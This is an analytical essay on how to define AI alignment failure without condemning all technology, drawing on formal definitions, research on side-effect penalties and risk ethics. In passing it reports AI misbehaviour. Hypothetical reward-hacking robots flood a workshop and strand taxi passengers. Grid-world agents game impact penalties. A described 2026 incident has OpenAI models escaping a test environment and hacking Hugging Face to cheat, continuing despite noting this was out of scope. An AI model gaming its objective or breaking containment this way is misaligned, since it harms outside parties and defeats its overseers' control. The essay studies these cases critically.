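# Defining AI alignment failure without labelling nearly all technology unsafe

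## The argument and the ideas it depends on

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Misalignment, or alignment failure, is a mismatch between what a system does or aims at and what people wanted. Such mismatches are hard to avoid, because whoever builds a system has to write down a goal for it, and that goal rarely covers everything people care about. Researchers mostly agree on this, but they disagree about which mismatches should count as alignment failures. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) argued in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* that the usual definition is so broad that it makes nearly all technology unsafe, including cattle farming and the combustion engine, and is therefore useless.

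### Goals, rewards and a flooded room

The 2020 paper uses the example of a robot whose job is to fill a cauldron with water. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, used the same example in a 2016 talk, *AI Alignment*, borrowing the scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*. The designer has to write down "fill the cauldron" in a form the machine can use, such as a formula or a list of requirements. What the designer writes down is the specified goal. Here it is a reward function, a rule that scores every outcome 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not.

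The robot also needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. "Pour if the water is below the rim, otherwise stop" is a policy, and so is "pour, whatever the sensor shows". Reinforcement learning finds a policy without a person writing it. The system repeatedly acts, receives a reward score, and adjusts its policy to score higher. This training pushes up the expected reward. When the reward is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, the expected reward is the probability that the cauldron is full.

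The flood happens because the probability that the cauldron is full never quite reaches 1, since the sensor might be faulty or the cauldron might leak. Suppose one careful filling brings it to 0.99 and a hundred more buckets bring it to 0.9999. The extra buckets earn 0.0099 and nothing in the reward function counts against them, so the policy that keeps pouring scores higher than the one that stops. Yudkowsky sketches a person's scoring as 1 for a full cauldron, minus 10 for a flooded workshop, plus 0.2 if the result is funny, something like minus 1,000 if somebody dies, and so on without end. On that scale, the hundred buckets gain 0.0099 and lose 10. Shalev-Shwartz says in the slides *On the Ethics of Building AI Responsibly* that nobody cares whether the cauldron is 99.9% or 100% full, and that the reward function does not reflect this.

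Yudkowsky adds that the crude reward would have led to the right result if the robot could only leave the cauldron full or leave it empty. The missing terms start to matter when the robot has more options than the designer thought about.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a robot need not be extraordinarily capable to behave like this, and they give an example that they think required only the technology of 2020. A company puts millions of self-driving taxis on the road and lets them keep learning there by reinforcement. The reward has three parts: a penalty for accidents, a penalty for driving below the legal speed, and a penalty for jerky movement. One day all the cars stop, let their passengers out, lock their doors and drive down the motorway at exactly the legal speed. Their score is close to perfect because there are no accidents, no delays and hardly any jerky movement. The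 designers forgot to include in the reward that people should be able to use the service.

### The argument in steps

The 2020 paper argues that practitioners and regulators should take the alignment problem seriously, and that so few do because of how it is defined. The steps of its argument are as follows.

1. An alignment failure is any harmful gap between the goal a designer specified and the outcome people wanted, however the gap came about. (Call this the broad definition.)
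2. Every widely used technology has had harmful effects that its makers did not want.
3. So every widely used technology suffers from alignment failure.
4. A definition that excludes nothing is useless.
5. So the broad definition is useless.

They illustrate the second premise with examples. As people demand more meat, farmers keep more cattle, which give off methane that warms the climate. Engineers built the combustion engine to move people, and billions of cars now warm the climate too. Netflix refined a system that uses data on what viewers like to recommend films, and this led to "binge viewing", the habit of watching episode after episode. In the slides, Shalev-Shwartz adds the study of mass and energy, which led to the atomic bomb.

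These examples vary in quality. The engine is the strongest, since the harm is large and no engine maker was aiming at it. With cattle it is harder to say who the designer was or what goal anyone specified, and the broad definition covers methane only if a "specified goal" can be whatever a society demands. Binge viewing is the weakest, since the paper acknowledges in a footnote that nobody yet knows whether it is good or bad for society. If it turns out to be harmless, it is a surprise but not a failure. The paper also switches between "all technology" and "almost all", which matters to the logic because a definition that doesn't count even a few technologies as failures does exclude something. Still, the second premise does not need every example to hold. To reject it, someone would have to find a widely used technology that has never had a harmful side effect, and then explain why a definition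 that counts every other technology as a failure is worth having.

"Useless" in the fourth premise can mean two things. The paper's objection is that the definition would be uninformative, since "a theory that cannot place boundaries to its domain is inevitably vacuous". If the label applies to everything, a buyer or inspector learns nothing from seeing it on one product. The objection in the slides is practical. Shalev-Shwartz writes that harm of this remote sort "can only be avoided by stopping progress", so a rule that forbade it would forbid invention. Both objections assume that the definition gives a yes-or-no answer. A definition that measured degree, and rated the engine far higher than the bicycle, would avoid at least the first objection.

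The paper's remedy is to count as alignment failure only the harm that arises when a learning system changes the world to raise its reward. Other writers define alignment failure differently, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing among the definitions.

### Too wide, too narrow, and often both

A definition of "unsafe" is over-inclusive if it covers things nobody has reason to call unsafe, and under-inclusive if it leaves out things there is good reason to call unsafe. Suppose a nursery wants to protect children with nut allergies. A ban on "any food that could make a child ill" is over-inclusive, because any food can make some child ill and so the ban rules out all food. A ban on peanuts is under-inclusive, because it allows cashews. A ban on every packet with a "may contain nuts" warning is both, because it rules out plain crackers that carry the warning and allows unlabelled home-made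 cashew biscuits.

The broad definition of alignment failure resembles the ban on any food that could make a child ill, and people do use wording this broad. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) calls an AI system safe if it avoids "causing unintended harmful outcomes" to people, institutions or the environment. By the same standard, every petrol engine ever built would be unsafe. The word "unintended" separates accidents, which the paper assigns to safety, from deliberate attacks, which it assigns to security, but it does not separate nearby accidents from remote ones.

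AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes alignment as developing systems that operate according to our goals, "without unintended or harmful behaviours". This is wider than Lin and colleagues' definition in one respect, because the "or" includes unintended behaviours that harm nobody. It is narrower in another, because it covers behaviours rather than outcomes. Pouring water is something a robot does, but changing the climate is hardly something an engine does in the same sense. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes misalignment as any behaviour "not in line with relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". One of its examples is an AI that acts for its user with "unintended negative consequences".

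Some definitions are broad without mentioning harm. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one current usage in which an AI is aligned if it does what we want, which makes any bug a misalignment. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, holds that misalignment emerges whenever an AI system's objectives are mis-specified or the system and the people who rely on it have unequal information. The second condition is broad because almost any complex machine probably has information that its users lack.

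Großmann (2026) identifies a further weakness of "unintended" in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, which is that nobody can observe an intention directly. The intention might be the literal instruction, the broader aim behind it, the consequence the user expected, or an outcome the user would have approved of if asked. Unless someone specifies which of these is meant before the system runs, almost any harm can be called unintended afterwards, and "misalignment" becomes a catch-all for bad outcomes.

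### What hangs on the wording

Definitions like these would do little damage in a dictionary. They do more in the three places where people now put them to work.

One is the decision to put a product into use. Regulations and company commitments already require AI developers to assess risks, and Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, point out that these assessments determine whether systems costing billions of dollars can be deployed. An assessor who applied the broad definition would have to reject all of them. The assessor would more likely apply some other, unwritten standard without saying so.

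The definition of misalignment also affects reporting. OpenAI's *Research and releases* page lists a framework for investigating and disclosing model misalignment, along with six initial reports, and the definition used there determines what outsiders hear about. According to Großmann, recent working definitions from OpenAI and from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, cover unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour whether or not any harm follows. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, instead sorts events by harm. In July 2026 it logged a case in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The monitor's entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classes the case as an "incident"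 rather than a "hazard" because the malfunction "directly led" to a cyberattack. Without the word "directly", the monitor would have to trace every remote consequence of every AI product. If the models had tried the hack and failed, the case could still have counted as misalignment under the working definitions Großmann describes, but the OECD's monitor would have had no completed attack to log.

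The last idea is mathematical proof. Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification was the right one. Casper and colleagues gloss them as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" A theorem can provide only verification. As Großmann notes of proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, a guarantee depends on the chosen specification and the accompanying model of the world. The 2020 paper, for example, proves that learning from a fixed body of data is "safe" by its narrower definition, but notes that the same method may well fail the broad one. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the word "safe" cannot tell which definition it refers to.

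### Unsafe, misaligned, to blame

Much of the trouble comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether the system is unsafe, meaning likely enough to do serious enough harm. The second is whether it is misaligned, meaning that it does or aims at something other than what people wanted. The third is whether anybody is to blame.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives safety and misalignment separate glossary entries. It defines safety as being unlikely to cause harm, through misuse or malfunction, and misalignment as an AI's tendency to act against what people intend or value, or against their norms. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, draws the distinction more sharply, using safety engineering. Khlaaf argues that meeting the designers' intent is a requirement like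 any other, and that a system can meet it and still hurt people. For example, a self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. Under a separate safety requirement, it must not cross the lane marking if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. A car that always gets into the correct lane but makes the driver behind brake hard each time is unsafe, even though it does what its designers asked.

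The empty taxis on the motorway are the reverse case. They are about as misaligned as a taxi can be, yet Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that no catastrophe has happened. The taxis damage the public's confidence in the service.

Blame falls on people and depends on what they could have known. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If Transformers later did severe harm to society, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a definition based only on consequences, although it did what people at the time wanted. Negligence law avoids this by judging an action on the knowledge available at the time. Likewise, the inventors of the combustion engine had little reason to think about the climate, while a firm that sells engines now has every reason to, so the question of blame has a different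 answer for each even though the exhaust is the same.

The Hugging Face break-in shows that whether a model was misaligned, how much harm it did and whether its developers were careless are separate questions. Großmann reports that METR called the break-in a misalignment incident. There is some reason to call it that, since one of the agents stated that an attack on outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope" and carried on because its peers were doing it. The harm was limited, since the models took no customer data. Neither fact settles whether the people who built the test environment were careless.

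The 2020 argument conflates whether a technology is misaligned with whether it is unsafe. Steps 1 to 3 are about misalignment, but the paper's objection is that the broad definition "deems all technology as un-safe", which follows only if every misaligned thing is unsafe. A fair defence of the argument is that the broad definition encourages this confusion. It infers misalignment from harm, so a machine that does damage counts as misaligned even if it did exactly what its makers asked. A legislator who kept the two questions separate could tax petrol for its effect on the climate without having to show that anyone had given the engine the wrong goal.

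## Writing the broad definition down and testing what it condemns

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write the broad definition out in mathematics before rejecting it. They treat the world as a chain of states, each describing everything that matters at one moment, including things the machine cannot sense. At each step the machine gets an observation, which may be partial or noisy, and takes an action. The world then moves to its next state. A run of T states is a course of events, written s. The policy, π, gives the probability of each action after each observation. The policy and the workings of the world determine P_π, the probability of each course of events.

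### The three definitions

Definition 1 introduces the alignment verifier, R_a, a function that returns 1 if a course of events is acceptable and 0 if it is catastrophic. A full cauldron in a dry workshop gets 1, and a full cauldron in a flooded workshop gets 0. Unlike the reward function R, which the designer wrote down, R_a is the verdict people would give if they could see everything that happened. The definition doesn't require anyone to have R_a in a form that a computer could run.

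Definition 2 adds the tolerance, δ. A set of probabilities P over courses of events is δ-aligned if

P[R_a(s) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ.

If δ is 0.01, acceptable courses of events must have a combined probability of at least 99%.

Under Definition 3, a reward function R is an (ε, δ)-aligned objective if P_π is δ-aligned for every policy π whose expected reward is within ε of the highest possible. The definition includes ε because training rarely finds the best policy. With ε at 0.01, the policy that fills the cauldron once and the policy that adds a hundred buckets both qualify, and the second floods the workshop, so the reward function fails. It fails even if training happens to produce the robot that fills the cauldron once, because Definition 3 tests the written goal, not any one machine. Raising ε makes the test harder to pass because it covers more policies, while raising δ makes it easier.

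In their 2020 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that, "to the best of our understanding", earlier writers on alignment had in mind ε = δ = 0. Those writers mostly used words rather than formulas. They described a machine that finds the best possible policy, which suggests ε = 0, and said the outcome must not be catastrophic, without mentioning acceptable odds, which suggests δ = 0. The δ = 0 reading is open to doubt, because Yudkowsky, in his sketch of a person's scoring, gives a death a large but finite penalty, so a small enough chance of one could be acceptable.

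### Why a huge penalty does not help

There is a simple way to make almost any reward function pass, and the paper mentions it in order to set it aside. The designer replaces R with

R + c(R_a − 1),

where c is a very large number. If the course of events is acceptable, the bracket is 0 and the reward stays the same. If it is catastrophic, the bracket is −1 and the machine loses c.

To find how large c has to be, suppose that R always lies between 0 and 1, and that some cautious policy leads to catastrophe with probability p₀, which is less than the tolerance δ. The cautious policy scores at least −c·p₀ under the new reward, and a policy that leads to catastrophe with probability p scores at most 1 − c·p. So any policy within ε of the best must have p no greater than p₀ + (1 + ε)/c. If δ is 1%, p₀ is 0.5% and ε is 0.01, a penalty of 202 is enough.

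Although the arithmetic is no obstacle, somebody has to give the machine R_a as a program. A sensor on the workshop floor can detect a flood, but no sensor can detect everything on Yudkowsky's endless list, and anyone who could write that list as code would already have solved the alignment problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that people often have an intuitive notion of R_a that they cannot efficiently turn into a computer function.

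The calculation also explains the word "almost", because it works only if p₀ is below δ. If even the most cautious policy leaves the chance of catastrophe above the tolerance, no reward function can pass.

### A taxi fleet that works as designed

The paper's main counterexample to Definition 3 involves another fleet of self-driving taxis. In the earlier example, the designers forgot to mention passengers. This time the reward covers safety, usefulness, comfort and everything else a good designer would think of. The company puts millions of cars on the road, and they drive as intended. Over time, professional drivers lose their jobs, and social unrest follows.

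The policy is within ε of the best, so it counts under Definition 3. R_a gives 0 to courses of events that contain the unrest. If the probability of the unrest exceeds δ, the reward function is not (ε, δ)-aligned, and the fleet has an alignment problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues find this absurd, since any labour-saving machine could have the same effect. They add that a fleet built purely from recorded driving data, with no trial and error on the road, would fail in the same way. Definition 3 depends only on what the policy does in the world, however engineers arrived at it.

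The absurdity seems real to me only in part, an engineer might reply, because the paper files the job losses under "butterfly effects".

A driverless taxi takes a driver's job simply by working, so the job loss is not a butterfly effect, which is a remote harm at the end of a long causal chain. The engineer could accept that the reward function is not to blame and still think somebody should include the harm in an assessment of the fleet.

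### What counts, how likely, and for how long

The taxi case shows that one well-made product can fail. Extending that result to nearly all technology requires choosing settings that the definition leaves open, starting with which outcomes R_a scores as catastrophic. The paper describes a score of 0 both as "catastrophic" and as not aligned with human interests, which are very different thresholds. If R_a is 0 only for events that kill a million people, binge viewing passes easily. If any harm to anyone scores 0, a kettle fails because it can burn a hand. It even fails because of burns on the other side of the world, since a course of events describes everything that happens.

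The tolerance, δ, matters just as much. At δ = 0, a reward function fails if there is any chance of catastrophe, so nothing real can pass. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that full alignment is impossible in theory as well as in practice, and compare the designer to someone building a playground. The builder can lower the climbing frame, soften the ground and remove sharp edges, but some child will still fall. The useful question is which remaining risk people can accept. Once δ is above zero, however, claiming that a technology fails requires an estimate of its risk, and the 2020 paper gives none for engines, cattle or anything else.

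Then there is the length of time, T. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the same every year and independent of the years before. The chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is

1 − 0.999^T.

At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk after ten years is 0.996%, just inside a tolerance of 1%. After eleven years it is 1.09%, and the same unchanged technology fails. The total reaches 9.5% after a century and just over half after 693 years. If the yearly risk stays constant, any technology will fail over a long enough period. But if the risk started at 0.1% and halved every year, the total would never reach 0.2%, so the technology would always stay within the tolerance.

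### A doorstop can fail

So far, the 0.1% could come from the technology or from a war unrelated to it. Definition 3 does not distinguish between the two because it has no causal requirement.

At each step, the formula for P_π multiplies the chance of the next state given everything so far, the chance of the observation given the state, and the chance of the action given the observation. Only the chance of the action depends on the machine. A doorstop can be treated as a machine with one available action, staying put. It takes that action with probability 1, so it doesn't change the product, and P_π is just the world's own probabilities. If the world has a 0.1% yearly chance of nuclear war, the doorstop passes for ten years and fails in the eleventh.

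Useful machines can also fail this test. If the tolerance is a 1% chance of catastrophe, a system that deflects asteroids and cuts that chance from 5% to 2% fails. A machine that raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.9% passes, although it makes catastrophe nine times as likely. The definition is therefore both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

The problem with the broad definition is that it has no term for the difference the machine made. A definition could include such a term without saying anything about how the machine learns. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead blame remote side effects, which every technology has, but a doorstop can fail the definition's test without any side effects.

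### Subtracting the world without the machine

The obvious repair is to compare. Let P_∅ stand for the probabilities of the various courses of events if the machine does nothing. The repaired definition requires

P_π[R_a(s) = 0] − P_∅[R_a(s) = 0] ≤ δ.

The doorstop now scores exactly zero and always passes. The asteroid system scores minus three percentage points and also passes. The taxi fleet may still fail. If the chance of serious unrest is 3% without the fleet and 8% with it, the fleet scores five points and fails at any tolerance below that.

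When R_a is very strict, the repaired definition passes everything, including the engine. If any harm to anyone earns a 0, then every realistic course of events scores 0 with or without the machine, so the difference is zero. The same verifier made everything fail under the original definition. The problem is that R_a gives the whole history of a world one of only two scores, so a world with a thousand harms scores no worse than a world with one.

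Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, measure failure by degree instead. They observe that much theoretical work compares an AI's performance with the best possible performance, which makes anything short of perfection look like a failure. They start from the baseline value, which is the value the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below this baseline is harmful, but the harm may be trivial, as when a robot knocks over a vase. They therefore add a much lower marker, the orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants. In their example, somebody has spent years building a city in the game Minecraft, and the orthogonal value is roughly the value that would remain if every cell held a random block.

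Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for a degree η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

In a small example, Marklund and colleagues calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0. An agent that lowered the value to 3.9 would have undone half of what people had, so its performance would be 0.5-catastrophic. The definition makes sense only when the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value, which they expect in realistic cases.

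This answers the complaint that the label applies to everything. A technology whose benefits outweigh its harms, which may well include the combustion engine, stays above the baseline and is not catastrophic to any degree. But an average can stay high despite a small chance of disaster. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of raising the value from 7.8 to 8.6 and a 1% chance of bringing it down to 0. The expected value is about 8.5, so the agent passes. It would have failed Definition 2 at any tolerance below 1%. The values are also the designer's own, so the unemployed taxi drivers count only as far as the designer cares about them.

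### What "doing nothing" means

The repaired definition assumes that people know what would have happened without the machine. Researchers who study side effects have worked on that problem for years. To train machines that avoid needless damage, they subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the machine changes the world too much, and measuring that change requires the same kind of baseline.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) use the world in which the AI is never switched on as their baseline. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the "on" signal through a wire in an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI should then act so that the world where the signal gets through looks much like the world where it doesn't.

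Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested three baselines in grid worlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. One baseline is the starting state, the world as the machine found it. In the test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With this baseline, two of the three penalties they tried led the machine to take the sushi off the belt, because a customer eating it would change the world from its starting state.

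Another baseline is inaction, the world as it would now be if the machine had never acted. In this test, the belt carries a vase that will fall and break, and the machine earns a reward for taking the vase off. Under several of the penalties, the machine took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the machine had never acted.

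Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a baseline that avoids both problems. At every step they compare the chosen action with doing nothing at that step alone, a method they call stepwise inaction. Their penalty for an action a in a state s is

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ is doing nothing and Q_i is the best total score the machine could still achieve on some other goal i. An action costs a lot if it makes many other goals much easier or much harder to reach. The attraction is that nobody has to write R_a down. Turner and colleagues used randomly generated goals, and five of them were enough to prevent side effects in one of their grid worlds.

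Stepwise inaction has its own failures. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in the 2018 paper that if a machine driving a car on a winding road does nothing at any moment, the car crashes, so the machine gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, which is minor compared with a crash. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a machine that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the machine has no reason to close the door. The 2020 paper therefore returns to comparing with a machine that never acted, and relies on the task reward to stop the machine from putting rescued vases back. It does not settle how to choose the default behaviour.

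The same choice of baseline would decide what a definition of alignment failure implies for the combustion engine. If the baseline is the world of 1880, everything that has changed since counts as an effect of the engine. If it is a world in which nobody invented the engine, the result depends on whether people would have burned coal in steam cars or gone straight to batteries. If it is a world in which every engine is switched off tomorrow, the engine counts as saving lives, because without it food would stop reaching the cities. The result also depends on whether the definition is applied to one engine or to all of them. One engine makes no measurable difference to the climate, so only the billion engines together can fail. Armstrong and Levinstein note a similar risk with AI, that many low-impact systems could together have a large impact.

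*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing AI agents' actions by their side effects, measured against a baseline agreed by contract. The contract specifies in advance what counts as doing nothing and which outside things matter, such as financial ledgers, databases and legal commitments. The operator therefore cannot choose a more favourable baseline after seeing the price. That may be all an insurer needs, but two parties can still agree on a bad baseline.

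### When breakfast decides an election

Even with a settled baseline, almost any action seems to make an enormous difference, which Armstrong and Levinstein call the fundamental challenge of their approach. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) uses an even smaller action, lifting a finger. The movement disturbs the air and changes the weather, so a couple conceives a child seconds later than they otherwise would have, and a different person is born.

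Under a definition that compared what happened with what would otherwise have happened, the breakfast would have as large an impact as a coup. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest asking instead what anyone could have predicted beforehand. Before the election, nobody knows whether apricots favour Alice or Bob, so the breakfast doesn't change either candidate's predicted chances. Naiff and Goel also hold that only predictable impact should count.

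The repaired definition already works this way if people estimate its two probabilities in advance. As far as anybody can tell, chaotic effects are as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one, so they cancel when one probability is subtracted from the other. This weakens an important step in the 2020 argument by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who say that catastrophes from butterfly effects are inevitable in complex systems and that this rules out all technology. Comparing the probabilities in advance removes the problem for butterfly effects in the strict sense, but not for effects that push in a known direction, such as exhaust that warms the climate and driverless cars that replace drivers.

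Relying on predictions made in advance creates another problem, which Krakovna and colleagues describe in the 2020 paper. Suppose a person who may walk into a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. A robot that locked the person out and smashed the vase itself one time in ten would leave the average number of broken vases unchanged. Catching that robot requires holding chance fixed and comparing the outcome with what would otherwise have happened on that particular day. Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do that outside a simulator, and doing it would also make the breakfast count as the cause of Alice's victory again.

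Predictability does not determine which changes matter, either. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would be a trivial change by comparison if measured by the mass displaced. Armstrong and Levinstein try to solve this problem by tracking billions of varied quantities, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that no AI could take over the world without disturbing some of them. But whoever chooses the quantities still has to know roughly what people care about, which is what R_a was supposed to contain.

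Nobody can yet run these comparisons on the systems people are worried about. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that measures of impact are limited to simple settings such as grid worlds, because they need fully observable states. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that, for agents built on language models, researchers have mostly looked for side effects when testing finished models, for instance by replacing real tools with simulated ones and watching for risky actions. Such tests can show that an agent deletes files it should have kept, but they don't measure how much more likely unrest is with the agent than without it.

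### Which versions of the argument hold

Whether nearly all technology fails depends on the settings. The table assumes that catastrophe is always possible, and "compared" means that the definition subtracts the chance that catastrophe would occur if the machine did nothing.

| Version of the definition | The doorstop | Does nearly all technology fail? |
|---|---|---|
| As written, δ = 0 | Fails | Yes, along with everything else |
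| As written, δ = 1%, constant yearly risk, no time limit | Fails | Yes, along with everything else |
| As written, δ = 1%, ten years, world risk of 0.1% a year | Passes narrowly | Anything that adds more than about 0.004 percentage points fails |
| Compared, any harm scores 0 | Passes | No, everything passes |
| Compared, only mass death scores 0, δ = 1%, fixed period | Passes | No, only what adds more than one percentage point |

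The 2020 argument is valid against the definition attributed there to the earlier literature, with δ = 0. It is also valid for any tolerance below 100% if the yearly risk is constant and there is no time limit. In both cases the argument proves too much, because doing nothing also fails. The argument is no longer valid against a definition that combines a comparison, a severe standard of catastrophe, a tolerance above zero and a fixed period. Only a short list of technologies then fails, those that predictably make something terrible more likely, and a buyer or inspector would learn something from finding a product on it.

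The repair does not answer another objection from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. The short list could include combustion engines as a group, and no one thinks an engine is a misaligned AI. A regulator of dangerous products can accept this, since engines belong on such a list if they are dangerous enough. But for a researcher who wants to know which machines went wrong because of the goals people gave them, the list mixes harm from those goals with other harm, and no choice of tolerance, period or baseline will separate the two.

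## The same problem in moral rules against causing harm

Moral philosophers encountered this problem independently of AI. Most people believe it is wrong to harm others. But almost any action carries some chance of hurting somebody, and over a long enough period it almost certainly will, so a strict rule against causing harm seems to forbid ordinary life. Philosophers have tried to narrow the rule according to whether those affected consented, how large the risk was, how the act led to the harm, what the person could foresee and what they intended. Anyone narrowing a definition of alignment failure has much the same options.

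### A right against toast

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harming people would still violate their rights, if harming them does. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* considers the strictest answer, that a ban on causing an outcome also bans making it more likely by any amount. It calls this answer "socially untenable" because nobody could then drive a car.

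Smith uses a smaller risk in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*. When A makes toast, the chance that this starts a fire that kills B is on the order of one in billions. B could die in a fire anyway, so Smith counts only the risk that comes from the toast. The same subtraction exempted the doorstop, but it does not exempt the toast, because A does add a little risk. Yet hardly anyone thinks B has a right that A eat something else. Writers on the ethics of risk, including Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff in a 2011 survey, call this the problem of paralysis.

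An exception for risks that people consent to would not easily cover ordinary driving. A passenger who climbs into a racing car has agreed to the danger, but an ordinary driver would need the agreement of every pedestrian along the route, and any one of them could prevent the trip by refusing. If going outdoors counted as agreement, people who have to go out to work would be agreeing without a real choice.

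Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, begins with a right not to be exposed to risk by others, which can be overridden. Hansson thinks others may expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, two people who drive past each other's houses both accept a little danger, and both get to use a car. This justification is weaker for someone who lives beside a chemical plant and gets no wage or other benefit from it.

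Smith mentions another fix, that people have a right only against high risks, such as a game of Russian roulette. The toast then violates no right. But small risks add up. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a million people each independently impose half that risk on the same person. That person has about a 39% chance of being harmed, yet nobody has violated any right. In *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), Holm examines the threshold alongside the idea that rights are not absolute, which would let people impose a risk if they compensated for it. But a driver who owed compensation to every stranger on the road for every journey would be nearly as stuck as one who had to ask their permission.

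The remaining answer is to require reasonable precaution. A may make toast, but should not leave it burning and go out. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, defends two principles meant to respect both the people exposed to a risk and the people who impose it, since a rule that forbade toast would wrong A. A driver's legal duty of care also rests on the idea of precaution. Requiring precaution does not settle how much risk is acceptable once everyone has been careful. Hayenhjelm suggests in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that the limit should depend partly on whether people could repair the damage, so it is wrong to risk more repairable harm than anyone could realistically repair. This shifts attention from the probability of harm to the kind of harm, which helps when nobody knows the probability.

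### A trip to the supermarket

All these answers concern harm that probably won't happen, but *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) describes harm that almost certainly will. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. Some of those drivers may conceive a child that day, and the delay, like the lifted finger in Naiff and Goel's example, can change who is born. Everything that person later does then depends on the drive. An average American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in every thousand are fatal, so roughly one new motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal accident. The new people also affect who is born in later generations. MacAskill and Mogensen expect that, over time, a person's actions will cause and avert hundreds, thousands or perhaps even millions of fatal accidents.

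The argument is aimed at non-consequentialists, who hold that an action's results are not the only thing that matters morally. It goes roughly as follows.

1. An ordinary act will eventually cause many deaths and prevent many others, and nobody has more reason to expect the first than the second.
2. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing the same harm.
3. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons for doing an equal amount of good.
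4. Doing good oneself does not matter much more than letting the same good happen.
5. When the outcome is uncertain, people should weigh each possible outcome by its probability.
6. So people should do as little as possible.

The third step comes from a case called Rescue. Five people will drown unless a driver reaches the beach in time, and the only route requires driving over somebody on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must stop, although going on would save five and kill one. The fourth step rests on a case in which someone could use a vial of medicine to save one person now, or let somebody else use it to save five. It is clearly right to give up the vial, but it might not be if personally saving a life counted for several times as much as somebody else saving one.

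A small calculation shows how these steps lead to paralysis. Let w be the weight of a death one causes compared with a death one prevents, and suppose the drive causes N deaths and prevents N others. The unforeseen effects then come to

N − wN = −(w − 1)N.

If w is 2 and N is 1,000, the trip would have to save more than 1,000 further lives to be permissible. If w is only 1.01, the trip would still have to save more than ten. Staying at home has no such penalty if someone who sits still only allows, rather than causes, what happens next.

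MacAskill and Mogensen think it is absurd to conclude that people should sit still, and they take this as a reason to give up one of the beliefs that led to that conclusion.

### Long chains and other people's choices

The fact that a harm passes through another person's decision is not enough to excuse whoever started it. MacAskill and Mogensen give the example of an arms trader who sells weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing that a competitor will make the sale otherwise. The dictator chooses to use the weapons, but the trader should still refuse to sell them. This is their reply to the natural objection that the driver did not kill anyone, because somebody else did, a century later, by driving badly.

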